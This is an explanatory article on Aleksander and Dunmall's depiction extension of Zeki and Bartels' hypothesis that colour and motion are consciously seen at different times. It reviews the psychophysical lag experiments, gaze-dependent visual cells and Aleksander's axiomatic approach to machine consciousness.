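# Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall on the asynchrony of visual consciousness

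## Zeki and Bartels' hypothesis: colour and motion are seen at different times

"An extension to the hypothesis of the asynchrony of visual consciousness" is a paper by Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall, engineers at Imperial College London, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in January 2000. It extends a 1998 hypothesis by the neuroscientists Semir Zeki, of University College London, and Andreas Bartels that seeing consists of several consciousnesses rather than one, with those for colour, motion and so on arising at slightly different times. Aleksander and Dunmall added a condition, which they called depiction, that brain cells must meet to contribute to the experience of a world "out there".

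Zeki and Bartels drew on 25 years of research into the anatomy and physiology of vision, but they relied most on a fairly simple experiment with coloured squares. To understand why that experiment mattered so much, one needs to know how the brain divides up the work of seeing.

### Separate areas and the binding problem

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly in V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. From there they travel to a belt of other areas that do different jobs. V4 is critical for colour and V5 for motion. Neuroscientists call this division functional specialisation, and Zeki did much to establish it. Zeki (2015) recounts in *Area V5* that the cells of V5 in the macaque respond to the direction of motion but not to colour. Macaques have good colour vision, so some other part of the brain had to be handling colour.

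There are good reasons for this arrangement. To work out a surface's colour, the brain has to compare the light from it with the light from its surroundings at the same moment. To detect motion, it has to compare at least two successive moments. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, adds that the attributes of objects vary independently; any shape can come in any colour, so the brain cannot infer one from the other.

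The first hints came from brain damage. In 1888 the Swiss ophthalmologist Louis Verrey described a woman of sixty who, after a stroke, saw the right half of her visual field in shades of grey, though her vision there was otherwise intact. Moutoussis (1996) tells this history in *Brain Strategies of Colour Perception*, a doctoral thesis that Zeki supervised, and also measures how clean the separation is in V2, an area between V1 and the specialised ones. Only 18 of the 178 cells he tested quantitatively showed a preference for both colour and orientation (the tilt of a line), so the separation is strong but not complete.

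Specialisation creates a puzzle known as the binding problem. Suppose a red ball rises while a green ball falls. The colour system registers red and green, and the motion system registers up and down, but this information alone doesn't determine which colour goes with which direction. Yet people see a red ball rising. Zeki has long argued that no final area of the cortex assembles the picture, since every area sends signals onward as well as receiving them. Most discussions of binding nevertheless assumed that colour and motion are joined before they are consciously experienced. Moutoussis and Zeki's experiment called this assumption into question.

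### The 1997 experiments

If different systems do different computations, they may well finish at different times. In *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision* (1997), Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki asked whether people also *see* the results at different times. According to the thesis, some thirty squares moved on a black screen. At any instant they were all red or all green, matched in brightness, and all moving up or all moving down. Colour and direction flipped back and forth at the same rate, and the experimenters varied the offset between the two cycles. At one offset, red squares always went up and green ones always went down. At another, the colour changed halfway through each movement, so that each colour spent equal time going each way. Subjects pressed one key for "green up, red down" and another for the reverse.

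Nobody can measure directly when a colour becomes conscious, so the experiment is designed to detect a difference between the times at which colour and motion become conscious. As an idealised example, suppose that each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds (ms), that people perceive motion 80 ms later than colour, and that the upward movement starts 125 ms before the squares turn red. On the screen, the red squares move up for 125 ms and then down for 125 ms. In perception, all the movement is shifted 80 ms later relative to the colour, so the upward movement seems to start only 45 ms before the red and covers 205 of the red period's 250 ms. The physical split of 50:50 becomes a perceived split of 82:18, and the subject sees red squares going up.

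The same arithmetic at other offsets shows where the lag can be read off:

| Upward motion starts before red by | Red with upward motion on the screen | Red with upward motion as perceived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 68% |
| 80 ms | 68% | 100% |
| 125 ms | 50% | 82% |
| 205 ms | 18% | 50% |

A subject without a lag could not tell which colour goes with which motion at 125 ms, where the pairings balance. This subject cannot tell at 205 ms, so the lag is the 80 ms difference. The pairing looks perfect when the motion leads by 80 ms, which is why researchers say that people pair a colour with the motion shown slightly earlier.

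Real subjects behaved in this way. Moutoussis ran nine of them at two speeds, with full cycles of 716 and 537 ms, and plotted their answers around a circle on which 360 degrees stood for one cycle. The curves came out rotated from the physically correct position by 39.1 degrees at the slower speed and 56.5 degrees at the faster one. Multiplying each fraction of a circle by the length of its cycle gives the lag:

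$$\frac{39.1}{360}\times 716 \approx 78\ \text{ms}, \qquad \frac{56.5}{360}\times 537 \approx 84\ \text{ms}.$$

(The philosopher Philippe Chuard, whose account is Chuard (2022), in *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents*, gives cycles of 706 and 565 ms for the published experiment, but the same lags.)

The comparison between the two speeds matters more than either number. A fixed delay should take up a larger share of a shorter cycle, so the rotation should grow as the alternation speeds up, while the delay in milliseconds stays roughly the same. The rotation grew in this way for eight of the nine subjects. A habit of answering, such as always reporting the colour at the end of each upward movement, would not obviously produce that pattern. Moutoussis still worried about such habits, and asked subjects to rate their confidence. One subject, whose curve had rotated by about 90 degrees,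 was most confident when each direction was physically half red and half green, and least confident when each direction had only one colour. It is hard to see why someone who saw the squares correctly and was following a rule would feel that way.

Other controls supported this conclusion. When subjects paired one direction of motion with another, the lag vanished, as expected if a single system handles both. In their second series, Moutoussis and Zeki gave the colour to one object and the motion to another and got the same results, so the lag does not depend on colour and motion belonging to the same object.

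### How large is the lag?

In Zeki's later summary, colour leads orientation by 40 ms and motion by about 80 ms. The order seems better supported than the size of the gaps. The thesis reports rotations, from two subjects, of 14.2 degrees for colour–orientation and 67.6 degrees for orientation–motion. These add up to 81.8 degrees, close to the 79.2 measured directly for colour–motion, but they put orientation much nearer to colour than Zeki's round figures do.

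Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, puts the lag between colour and motion at roughly 100 ms, and Chuard gives a range of 80 to 140 ms. Part of this variation comes from differences between people, which the original nine subjects already showed, and part comes from the stimulus. The lag is shorter when the motion turns through a small angle than when it reverses completely, and changes in luminance shift it by another 25 to 40 ms. Zeki sees this as support for his view, because if the lag reflects processing time, a stimulus that is quicker to process should shrink it. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki even produced an asynchrony within motion alone, and changed it by altering the moving stimuli.

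Moutoussis notes that the effect is clearest when the display alternates at one or two cycles per second. In much slower displays, a lag of 80 ms is too small a share of the cycle to change the pairing much, and in much faster ones people cannot do the task.

It is harder for the hypothesis to accommodate the fact that the lag depends on the question people are asked. When they are asked which *changed first*, the colour or the direction, instead of which colour went with which direction, the lag nearly disappears in some studies, to around 6 ms by Chuard's account. Zeki replies that if the task matters so much, the mechanisms behind the different tasks must run at different speeds. That may be so, but it is then less certain that the pairing task reveals when a colour becomes conscious. Some researchers explain the lag without supposing that people see colour earlier at all.

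### From a lag to several consciousnesses

Zeki and Bartels interpreted the lag as a real difference in when people become conscious of colour and motion. Their 1998 hypothesis combines this psychophysical claim with the anatomical one that separate systems process the two attributes. Zeki later summarised the argument in *Clive Bell's "Significant Form" and the neurobiology of aesthetics*. Visual consciousness is distributed in space because processing is spread over different places, and in time because people become aware of different attributes at different moments, so there must be several visual consciousnesses. Zeki and Bartels call each one a microconsciousness, the conscious experience of one attribute, produced by activity in one specialised system. A system can include more than one area. *Quantized visual awareness* describes the proposed colour system as starting with clusters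 of cells in V1 and running through V2 to V4.

In their third and boldest step, Zeki and Bartels proposed that when a colour and a motion appear together, the activity of cells in the colour system is *sufficient* for the experience of the colour. Those cells need not interact with cells in the motion system first. The lag makes this proposal attractive, because if the brain held back the colour until the motion was ready, people would see the two together and pair them correctly. They pair them wrongly, so the brain apparently does not hold the colour back.

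This implies a new view of binding, in which the brain joins experiences that are already conscious. If each system produces its own experience in its own time, binding cannot be what makes those experiences conscious. On this view, someone who watches the red ball rise experiences red first and upward motion some 80 ms later, and the brain then puts the two together. Zeki has since placed this joining after perception and outside the visual brain. Over longer periods, it works well enough that people don't notice the experiences were separate. The errors become apparent only when colours and directions of motion alternate rapidly.

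There is a gap between the second step and the third, though. The subjects had healthy brains, and their answers suggest that the experience of colour can occur before that of motion. The claim that the colour system can produce an experience on its own is stronger. To support it, it would help to see what happens when a specialised system loses the other systems it normally works with.

### Seeing motion without V1

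During the First World War, George Riddoch found that soldiers blinded in part of their visual field by gunshot wounds to V1 could consciously perceive movement there. Gordon Holmes, who rejected the idea of visual areas beyond V1, dismissed the finding, and it was forgotten. In the 1970s, researchers studying similar patients described "blindsight", the ability to respond to things in the blind field while denying any awareness of them. It became clear again only in the 1990s that some patients are consciously aware of movement in the blind field, a condition Zeki calls the Riddoch syndrome.

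His explanation is that V5 also receives signals that bypass V1. Signals that pass through V1 reach V5 after about 60 ms, while those that bypass it come from deeper structures, the lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar, and arrive after about 30 ms. The earlier signals come mostly from fast-moving things, which are what these patients see. A patient with the opposite damage, a lost V5 and an intact V1, could see slow motion but not fast. The syndrome also counts against the idea that activity in a specialised area becomes conscious only once the area has sent signals back to V1, since these patients have lost the part of V1 that would receive them.

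*Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes an independent and more striking case, a 21-year-old man whose scans showed no V1 on either side after strokes that had occurred by birth. He could tell the direction of drifting dots with perfect accuracy at speeds above 2 degrees per second, and said that he could "see" the motion when it was fast but not when it was slow. His brain had his whole life to reorganise, so the result may not apply to people injured as adults. Still, it is very direct evidence that a person can experience motion without V1.

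The evidence from these patients does not show that V5 alone could produce conscious vision, because they have lost only one area, or part of it, and kept the rest of their brains. Zeki calls their experience crude and much impoverished. He also reports that V5 cut off from V1 can be active in a patient who perceives nothing, and that even in a healthy brain some motion that activates V5 remains invisible. He suggests that perhaps only certain groups of cells within V5 have a direct link to conscious perception.

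If so, activity in the right system is not enough for experience, and some other property must distinguish the activity a person experiences from the activity that passes unnoticed. Zeki and Bartels propose where in the brain each experience occurs and in what order, but they do not identify that property. Moutoussis, who agrees with them, concedes in his 2012 review that nobody yet knows where or how a conscious percept arises.

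It also does not explain how the separate experiences come to be of the same world. The person who sees red and then upward motion sees both in the same ball, a few feet away and slightly to the left. Linking the two experiences by their timing would not give them that location. Each experience has to concern a particular place in relation to the viewer, and Aleksander and Dunmall wanted to build this into the activity of the cells themselves.

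## Aleksander and Dunmall's extension: firing that depicts a world out there

Aleksander and Dunmall kept Zeki and Bartels' idea that visual consciousness consists of separate experiences, slightly staggered in time. They added a requirement, depiction, that a cell's firing must represent both an element of the world and where that element is relative to the observer. A cell that responded to red but carried no information about its location would not meet this requirement, however strongly it fired.

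Depiction may therefore be the property that Zeki and Bartels left unidentified, and it would give the separate experiences of colour and motion a shared location.

In a set of tutorial slides, *Models Consciousness*, Aleksander (2004) breaks depiction down into its parts. He dates the theory to the 2000 paper but derives it from introspective axioms that came a year later, so the wording and order of the steps come from the later version.

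### The parts of depiction

Aleksander starts the derivation from the feeling of being in the middle of an "out there" world and asks what a mechanism would have to be like to support that feeling. He knows that psychologists shun introspection but thinks it is an acceptable way to develop designs.

He begins with the smallest visual events, such as a small patch of red at one spot. Each must have its own code, which he thinks is easy to arrange in anything made of cells, since different cells can stand for different events. He doesn't explain the requirement, but the reason is fairly clear. If two events produced exactly the same firing, nothing in the mechanism would correspond to the difference a person sees between them.

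These small events must also combine in the mechanism as they do in the world, so that the firing for a whole scene consists of the firing for its parts. Suppose a display has 100 spots, each either red or green. Two cells per spot, 200 in all, can represent all $2^{100}$ (about $1.3\times10^{30}$) possible displays. A system with a separate code for each whole display could never store them all, and it could not represent any display it had not stored.

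Composition also rules out arbitrary labels. A computer could label "red ball rising on the right" as 47 and respond to it sensibly, but no part of 47 corresponds to the ball or its colour.

A digital photograph passes both of these tests, because each pixel has its own value and together the pixels make up the picture. But the photograph doesn't record where the camera was pointing. If someone turns the camera, the ball appears on different pixels, just as if the ball had moved. Aleksander therefore adds a final part, locking, which is the dependence of visual "what" signals on muscular "where" signals. The "where" signals reflect how the eyes, head or body have turned. He treats locking as the source of "out-thereness".

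Aleksander briefly compares depiction to the sensorimotor account of the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that what people see depends on their practical grasp of how movement changes their sensations. Both tie vision to movement, but Noë describes a skill of the whole organism, while Aleksander looks for a property of cells.

### How locking works

Suppose a dot lies 5 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and the head stays still. If the eyes also point straight ahead, the image of the dot is 5 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze. Call this its retinal position, +5. (The eye's optics actually reverse the image, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Now the eyes turn 10 degrees to the right. The dot is suddenly to the left of where they are pointing, at −5. Adding the gaze angle to the retinal position recovers the place of the dot relative to the head:

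$$\text{place} = \text{retinal position} + \text{gaze angle}$$

| Situation | Gaze angle | Retinal position | Place relative to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes straight ahead | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| Eyes turned right, same dot | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Eyes turned right, dot moved further right | 10 | +5 | 15 |

The top and bottom rows matter most because the dot is in different places but has the same position on the retina. Visual processing could not distinguish these situations from the dot's image alone, but a signal about eye position can.

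If the head can turn too, its angle relative to the trunk must also be added. With the head turned 20 degrees right and the eyes centred in it, the original dot appears at −15 degrees on the retina, and −15 + 0 + 20 is again 5 degrees, this time relative to the body.

Cells don't literally do sums, so how might a brain achieve this? Many visual cells respond to a fixed spot on the retina but fire more or less strongly depending on where the eyes are pointing. Physiologists call this dependence a gain field. As a rough description,

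$$\text{response} = f(\text{retinal position}) \times k(\text{gaze angle}),$$

where $f$ describes which part of the retina the cell responds to and $k$ turns the response up or down. Such a cell is locked, but it cannot indicate a place by itself. If a favourable gaze angle triples its response, then a weak stimulus seen at that angle may produce the same firing as a stimulus three times as effective seen at an unfavourable one. The place becomes clear only from the activity of many such cells.

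Another cell could collect their signals and fire whenever something is at 5 degrees. It could receive input from one cell that responds when the retinal position is +5 and the gaze angle is 0, and from another that responds when the retinal position is −5 and the gaze angle is 10. Either input would be enough to make it fire.

This collecting cell would not work with separate inputs for retinal position and gaze. Suppose it had four inputs, for positions +5 and −5 and for gaze angles 0 and 10, and fired when any two were active. It would respond correctly to +5 with 0 and to −5 with 10. But it would respond equally to +5 with 10, which is a dot at 15 degrees, and to −5 with 0, which is a dot on the left. The "what" and the "where" have to be combined in the same cell before the signals are pooled, so it makes sense to look for locking in individual visual cells.

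*Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* describes computer simulations that support this route. They suggest that cells with gain fields are an important precursor of cells that respond to a place relative to the head.

### Colour and motion in one place

In the earlier example, a red ball rises while a green ball falls. Suppose the red ball is at 5 degrees right and the green ball is at 5 degrees left. If the cells of both systems are locked, activity in the colour system represents red at 5 and green at −5, and activity in the motion system represents upward at 5 and downward at −5. The shared places pair red with upward and green with downward, even though the motion cells become active later.

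This fits well with Zeki's suggestion that the visual brain has no central clock to synchronise its systems, and that activity in each is probably reset independently. A shared map of places could connect the systems' results without such a clock.

Timing still matters, though. Suppose light from the red ball reaches the eyes while they point straight ahead, and they then turn 10 degrees right before the motion system has finished. The motion system is still processing an image in which the ball was at +5. Adding the new gaze angle gives 15, which is wrong. To get 5, the system has to use the gaze angle from when the image arrived. Colour and motion can finish at different times, but each needs a gaze signal delayed to match its own processing time.

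In the slides, Aleksander presents locking as the mechanism of out-thereness and doesn't mention binding. The idea that colour and motion could be joined by their places follows naturally from the definition, but it is a further claim. Cells might need locking to contribute to the experience of an outside world even if the brain pairs colours with motions in some other way.

### Gaze signals in visual cells

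Aleksander and Dunmall had good reason to propose locking, because physiologists had been finding it in monkeys for years. The earliest report came from Andersen and Mountcastle, who studied area 7a of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. They flashed a light while a monkey held its gaze at different angles. According to *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, eye position significantly changed the responses of 61% of the cells. Responses tripled when the eyes moved 20 degrees towards a cell's preferred position.

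When the monkey could look around freely, the proportion fell to 10%. This is a slight problem for depiction, since animals and people usually look around freely as they experience the world. But the low figure deserves limited weight, because an effect of gaze is harder to detect when gaze keeps changing, and the task did not require the monkey to pay attention.

Aleksander lists thirteen studies as evidence of locking in the brain, next to a reference to the 2000 paper. The list can't simply be the paper's bibliography, because it includes a 2001 study by Bender and Youakim and a study of signals from the neck, by Gdowski and colleagues, that appeared late in 2000. The other eleven date from 1989 to 1999. Aleksander cites one of them, by Desimone, as evidence about attention, which is not obviously a muscular signal.

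The oldest is by Galletti and Battaglini, who in 1989 found cells in V3A, a visual area of the macaque beyond V1 and V2. The cells' response to a stimulus at the same spot on the retina depended on where the animal was looking. In 1993 Galletti and colleagues reported parietal cells that Aleksander describes as head-indexed. Such a cell responds to a place relative to the head, wherever the image falls on the retina, much like the collecting cell in the example above. By 1997 Galletti's group had also found that some activity in V6A, a visual area in the parietal cortex, was related to arm movements.

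Later experiments on V6A show more clearly that its gaze signal is separate from its visual one. In *Reaching activity in parietal area V6A of macaque*, two monkeys were tested in darkness, with only a small, very dim light to look at. Gaze direction still changed the activity of about half the cells while the monkeys held their gaze, and of about two-thirds while they reached or held an arm still. Hadjidimitrakis, Breveglieri and colleagues (2011), in *Fix Your Eyes in the Space You Could Reach*, found that the activity of many V6A cells depends on both the direction and the distance of the point the monkey is looking at.

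The evidence from V1 is more surprising, because researchers long regarded this area as little more than a map of the retina. In 1999 Trotter and Celebrini reported that gaze direction affects cells there too. In *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (2021), Linton says it affects half the cells in monkey V1.

Trotter's group had already shown that V1 cells respond to changes in vergence, the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight. The nearer an object is, the more the eyes have to turn inwards to look at it. For eyes 6.3 cm apart, looking at something a distance $d$ straight ahead, the angle is

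$$2\arctan\left(\frac{3.15\ \text{cm}}{d}\right).$$

The vergence angle is about 12 degrees at 30 cm, 3.6 degrees at 1 metre and 1.2 degrees at 3 metres, so vergence is a good guide to distance within arm's reach but a poor one across a room. To confirm that the cells were responding to vergence itself, the researchers changed it with prisms while keeping the retinal image and the eyes' focus constant. Gaze direction and vergence together specify a location in three dimensions. Trotter and Celebrini inferred that V1 cells are dedicated to particular volumes of space, which is close to what depiction requires.

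For an extension of Zeki and Bartels' hypothesis, though, the areas that matter most are V4 and V5. Aleksander's brief notes on the thirteen studies don't name V5, and they name V4 only for the 2001 study, which concerned attention. However, according to *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, researchers have found gain fields in V1, V2, V3, V4 and V5, as well as in several parietal areas, and they may be ubiquitous in the cortical areas related to vision. Gaze signals therefore reach both the cells critical for colour and those critical for motion, but this doesn't establish whether the two groups use the signals to represent the same place.

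### Does locking contribute to seeing?

Studies have also found gaze effects in people. Andersson, Etard and colleagues (2004), in *Early visual evoked potentials are modulated by eye position in humans*, recorded the brain's electrical response to the appearance of a pattern. Eye position changed the size of the response's first component, which researchers attribute to V1. The effect therefore appears before later areas have had much time to process the pattern and send signals back. Strappini, Pitzalis and colleagues (2014), in *Eye position modulates retinotopic responses in early visual areas*, also found an influence of eye position, with a bias towards whatever lies straight ahead. This bias suggests that gaze signals in these areas may give priority to what is in front of the observer, as well as supplying a neutral coordinate.

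V1 responses depend on learning and movement as well as on position relative to the observer. Sharma, Dragoi and colleagues (2003), in *V1 neurons signal acquisition of an internal representation of stimulus location*, found that individual cells were tuned to gaze direction, and that responses changed progressively when a stimulus kept appearing at one location but not when its location varied at random. Linton describes studies in which running activated V1 in mice even in darkness, and most of the cells that responded combined the animal's running speed with the visual flow past its eyes. Running speed is a signal about the body, so this is locking in a broad sense, though speed alone does not place anything "out there".

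None of this shows that locking has anything to do with consciousness. An animal reaching for fruit has to convert a position on its retina into a position relative to its arm, and it would need gaze signals for this whether or not it experienced anything. That seems enough to explain why the signals are present in V6A, which helps control reaching. It less obviously explains their presence in V4, but the brain could use them there to move the eyes or direct attention.

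Linton's argument poses a more specific problem. He distinguishes what contributes to visual experience from what people automatically infer from it. Someone who can read and someone who cannot may have the same visual experience of a page, he argues, although only one of them understands the words. He counts estimating distance as inference. If he is right, the vergence signals in V1 help people *judge* how far away the ball is, but the ball would look the same without them. Linton's claim is contentious, and even if it is correct, the left-and-right part of locking could still belong to seeing, because he does not reclassify direction as inference. But his argument shows that finding a "where" signal in a visual area, even V1, does not settle whether the signal is part of the experience.

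Gain fields occur in so many areas that locking is common enough to cover colour, motion and the other attributes, as Aleksander and Dunmall needed. But if nearly every visual area has locking, it can't do much to distinguish the activity a person experiences from the activity that goes unnoticed. One could test this by comparing gain fields in V5 during visible motion with those during motion that activates V5 but remains invisible. If they were equally strong, some other property would have to explain why the person sees one motion and not the other.

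## From the paper to machine consciousness

Aleksander could use depiction whether or not it separates conscious from unconscious activity in the brain. He was trying to design machines with the mechanisms of consciousness, and an engineer can build cells that meet a stated condition. In his 2004 slides, he gives a practical reason for wanting such machines: a robot exploring Mars by itself might need abilities that living things have because they are conscious. He also hoped that building them would clarify what being conscious is.

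Aleksander's own history of the project starts with a lecture in 1992. His book *Impossible Minds* followed in 1996, with one postulate and eleven corollaries. In *Systems with ‘subjective feelings’*, Aleksander and Morton (2019) trace their "basic guess" back to that book. They guess that one can find and analyse the relationship between mind and brain in a class of neural machines that build up experience. This guess appears to be the book's postulate. The theory of depiction came out in 2000, and Aleksander introduced the axioms in Skövde, Sweden, in 2001. He and Dunmall published the combined theory in 2003 as "Axioms and Tests for the Presence of Minimal Consciousness in Agents".

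### The machine before the paper

One machine predated the theory of depiction. Aleksander lists a system for imagining colour and shape under 1998, and he described a model of this kind in Times Higher Education. That model ran on Magnus, software he had developed with Brunel University in the early 1990s. Simulated muscles moved an "eye" around a scene stored in the computer. Separate networks handled colour and shape, and another network, the "awareness area", reconstructed what the eye had taken in.

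The system was meant to put what it saw into words and to form images from words. In *Neurocomputational models of visualisation*, Aleksander, Dunmall and Del Frate (1999) illustrate the problem with a blue banana with red spots, which most people can picture although they have never seen one. Their system managed simple forms of this. Words alone could activate the colour and shape networks, but the image formed only in the awareness area.

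An awareness area fits badly with Zeki and Bartels' hypothesis, in which no final area assembles the picture. Aleksander based the notion of such an area on Francis Crick and Christof Koch's idea that anything people are aware of is represented exactly in the firing of some neurons. He inferred that awareness takes place in particular areas, but left open whether a special one is needed. Depiction could remove the need for such an area, because a shared place could link the banana's colour to its shape.

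### Five axioms and their mechanisms

Aleksander derives a mechanism from each of his five introspective axioms.

| Axiom | Introspective statement | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | I am in the middle of a world "out there" | Depiction: firing built up from minimal events and locked to muscular signals |
| Imagination | I can recall such worlds and imagine new ones | Re-entry: feedback that sustains depictive firing |
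| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Signals that direct the senses to important events, or select what to imagine |
| Planning | I imagine future events and act to get what I want | Depictive states that lead on to one another in an order shaped by learning |
| Emotion | My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect them | Structures that evaluate perceived and imagined events and influence all the depictive ones |

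The perception axiom restates depiction in the first person. The imagination axiom adds re-entry, the feedback connections that let a network sustain or recreate a pattern of firing without the original input. Aleksander uses both axioms to label the 2000 theory, so re-entry was probably part of it from the start.

The attention and planning axioms mostly reuse these two mechanisms. Aleksander suggests that in imagination the brain can generate its own eye-position signal and use it to call up what belongs at that place. Planning again relies on re-entry, with one imagined state leading to the next. Only emotion needs a new kind of component. Aleksander proposes no separate mechanism for the self, which he expects to emerge when the other mechanisms work together.

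The axioms don't uniquely determine these mechanisms. A computer could "recall" a scene by loading a stored file, without any feedback between cells. Aleksander therefore based his choice of re-entry as much on his knowledge of brains and neural networks as on introspection.

### How re-entry works in a weightless network

Dunmall designed the Neural Representation Modeller (NRM), software for building models of brain regions, which Aleksander likens to the construction toy Meccano. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) describes the artificial neurons he used in NRM. They are "weightless", meaning that each uses a lookup table that pairs input patterns with outputs, whereas most artificial neurons multiply their inputs by adjustable weights. Given an unfamiliar pattern, the neuron produces the output paired with the stored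 pattern that differs from it in the fewest places. If no stored pattern is close enough, the neuron does not fire.

Aleksander trains such neurons by what he calls iconic learning. The picture shown to the network also serves as the correct answer, so the network's output comes to resemble it. If each neuron also receives some of the network's own output, the network can keep producing the picture after the input is gone.

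A small example shows why. Suppose that a picture has four pixels and the network has four neurons, one for each pixel. Each neuron receives all four pixels and the latest outputs of all four neurons, which makes eight inputs. In training, the network receives picture A, 1100, while its output is also 1100, and each neuron stores its pixel of A as the response to the input 1100 1100. The network learns picture B, 0011, in the same way.

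Now the picture disappears, and the neurons receive 0000 1100. This differs from the stored pattern for A in two places and from the one for B in six. Every neuron therefore repeats its pixel of A, and the network continues to hold A without the picture. If noise changes the output to 1000, the distances are three and five, so the next step restores A. Without the feedback, the neurons would receive only 0000, which is equally far from both pictures.

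Such a network is a state machine, a system whose next state depends on its present state and its input:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, i_t).$$

Here $s$ is the pattern of firing, $i$ is the input, and training fills in the function $f$. If picture B follows picture A in training, the network can learn the transition as well as the pictures. According to Aleksander and Morton, once the input becomes neutral, the network may stay in its state or move to one that followed it before, with probabilities that depend partly on its training. They call this exploration of past experience "thought".

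### What the machines did

In *Designing Conscious Systems*, Aleksander (2009) used a weightless network to model the tool-making of Betty, a crow studied at Oxford University. The network had 144 × 144 (20,736) neurons, though the caption gives 2,076, apparently by mistake. He trained it on a sequence of pictures from a successful attempt to get a food canister out of a jar with a bendable rod. When he then presented the first picture, the network ran through the steps of the solution. When the jar was empty, it ran through a different sequence with no action.

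The network replays a solution it has already received, so this demonstrates memory more than invention. Aleksander calls its states only "quasi-phenomenal" because they give a third-person view of the scene and lack the observer's own position, which depiction is supposed to supply.

Aleksander and Morton (2009), in *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, explain how to add it. While the eye looks at the nose of a face, at coordinates (0, 0), a group of neurons assigned to that position learns the nose. When the eye moves to the ear, at (1, 0), another group learns the ear. The network gradually builds a picture of the face larger than the small central area the eye sees sharply. In most of the monkey cells physiologists studied, gaze makes a cell's response stronger or weaker. The machine instead sends the image to different neurons, so its designers have built in a result that the brain would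 have to compute.

Aleksander also lists a mobile robot from 2002 that, by his account, depicted the world from its own point of view and could recall what it was not attending to. He says it attended to a colour of interest, decided what it wanted and got it. He credits it with only half of the planning axiom. A system from 2003 applied the first three axioms to the visual deficits of Parkinson's disease.

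Shanahan, who also worked at Imperial, gives a much fuller account of a system built with NRM. The system had almost 40,000 neurons and more than 3 million connections, and it controlled a simulated robot with a 64 × 64 pixel camera. Its layers represented the visual, motor and association cortex, the amygdala (which evaluated outcomes) and the basal ganglia (which selected actions). The robot's world contained one green, one red and one blue cylinder.

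Before the run, Shanahan trained the system to respond to the green cylinder by turning right or, less strongly, left. It also learned that turning right would bring the red cylinder into view and turning left the blue one, and that red was bad and blue was good. When the green cylinder appeared, the system favoured turning right, but a veto held this response back. Feedback produced an image of the red cylinder, the "punish" neurons became active, and the system no longer favoured turning right. It then rehearsed turning left, which produced an image of the blue cylinder and activated the "reward" neurons. The robot turned left after 23 cycles, or about 17 seconds. A purely reactive system would have turned right immediately.

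This is good evidence that re-entrant images can usefully change what a machine does, even though Shanahan supplied all the associations in advance. It is much weaker evidence for depiction. He says the architecture respects all five axioms, but his description of the visual layers doesn't include a signal for where the camera points. Although he used Dunmall's software, he relied on global workspace theory, not depiction, to distinguish conscious from non-conscious processing. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the system broadcasts it widely.

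### Would a depictive machine be conscious?

At a 2001 workshop on this question, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists agreed that no known law of nature forbids subjective feelings in artefacts. Their agreement leaves open which artefacts, if any, might have them.

The five axioms seem necessary to Aleksander, but he thinks a sufficient set may be very large and depend on the investigator. On this view, a machine would need all five mechanisms to be conscious, but having them would not guarantee it. Aphantasia casts doubt on whether all five are necessary, since people with it report that they cannot form mental images and nobody thinks they are unconscious. The list also varies, as in an article for Robohub where Aleksander gives the capacity to decide what to do as the fifth item and leaves out emotion.

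Panorama photography provides a simple objection to treating depiction as a sign of experience. A phone can use its motion sensors to place each new frame correctly in a wider scene, yet hardly anyone would say that the phone experiences a world "out there". Aleksander could answer that the phone lacks the other four mechanisms, but one can imagine adding feedback, a rule for selecting frames and a score for each outcome without becoming any more confident that the phone feels something.

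The computer scientist David Gamez raises related problems in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, a review of Aleksander and Morton's later work. Connecting a network to a layer that someone has labelled "motor data" does not make its states depictive, so the theory needs a mathematical definition of depiction. The mechanisms might also be necessary but not sufficient. If consciousness requires biological neurons as well, a computer version would not be conscious. Gamez's most interesting objection concerns imagination. An engineer could copy a network that has learned from the world. Cut off from their surroundings, the two networks would go through the same states and should be equally conscious, although only the original learned from the world. It is then hard to see why it should matter that the states came from experience.

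Aleksander accepts some of this in *Designing Conscious Systems*. He thinks it is wrong to pretend that a machine is conscious in the way a living organism is, and says that engineers who use the word must show that it benefits understanding or applications. He also grants that behaviour cannot settle whether a machine is conscious, because a list of instructions could simulate any conscious behaviour. His method is to display the machine's internal states on a screen and compare them with his own introspection. This can show that the machine represents a ball in the right place, but only the person looking at the screen sees the ball.

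Aleksander has a more ambitious reply to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (2007), he compares a pocket calculator with one on a computer screen. The two differ physically but do the same sums, and he argues that we can likewise discuss sensations in informational terms without tying them to a particular material. The comparison works for calculators because anything that reliably produces the right sums is calculating, but his critics dispute whether anything with the right organisation is feeling.

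He takes a similar approach to Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. He agrees that nobody can answer it and asks instead what a bat's brain must do for the bat to know. This is a sensible research question about bats because most people assume that bats have experiences, but whether a machine can have them is the question in dispute.

Aleksander's case is stronger when he treats the machines as models. In Times Higher Education, he called Magnus a non-living object whose best use is to reveal the mechanisms of living ones. In another article, he asked why sustained patterns of this kind should not occur in living beings if they occur in Magnus. A working model shows that a mechanism is possible, but only physiology can establish whether the brain uses it.

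### Later versions of the theory

In *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012), Aleksander and Morton kept depiction but added a requirement from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of integrated information. A conscious system's states must be distinct from many alternatives, and its parts must act on one another so that each state is a whole. They also proposed that muscular signals bind colour, movement and objects to a single region of space. Gamez thinks this richer theory avoids the conclusion that consciousness is everywhere better than Tononi's does, because a stone's states are unlikely to be depictive.

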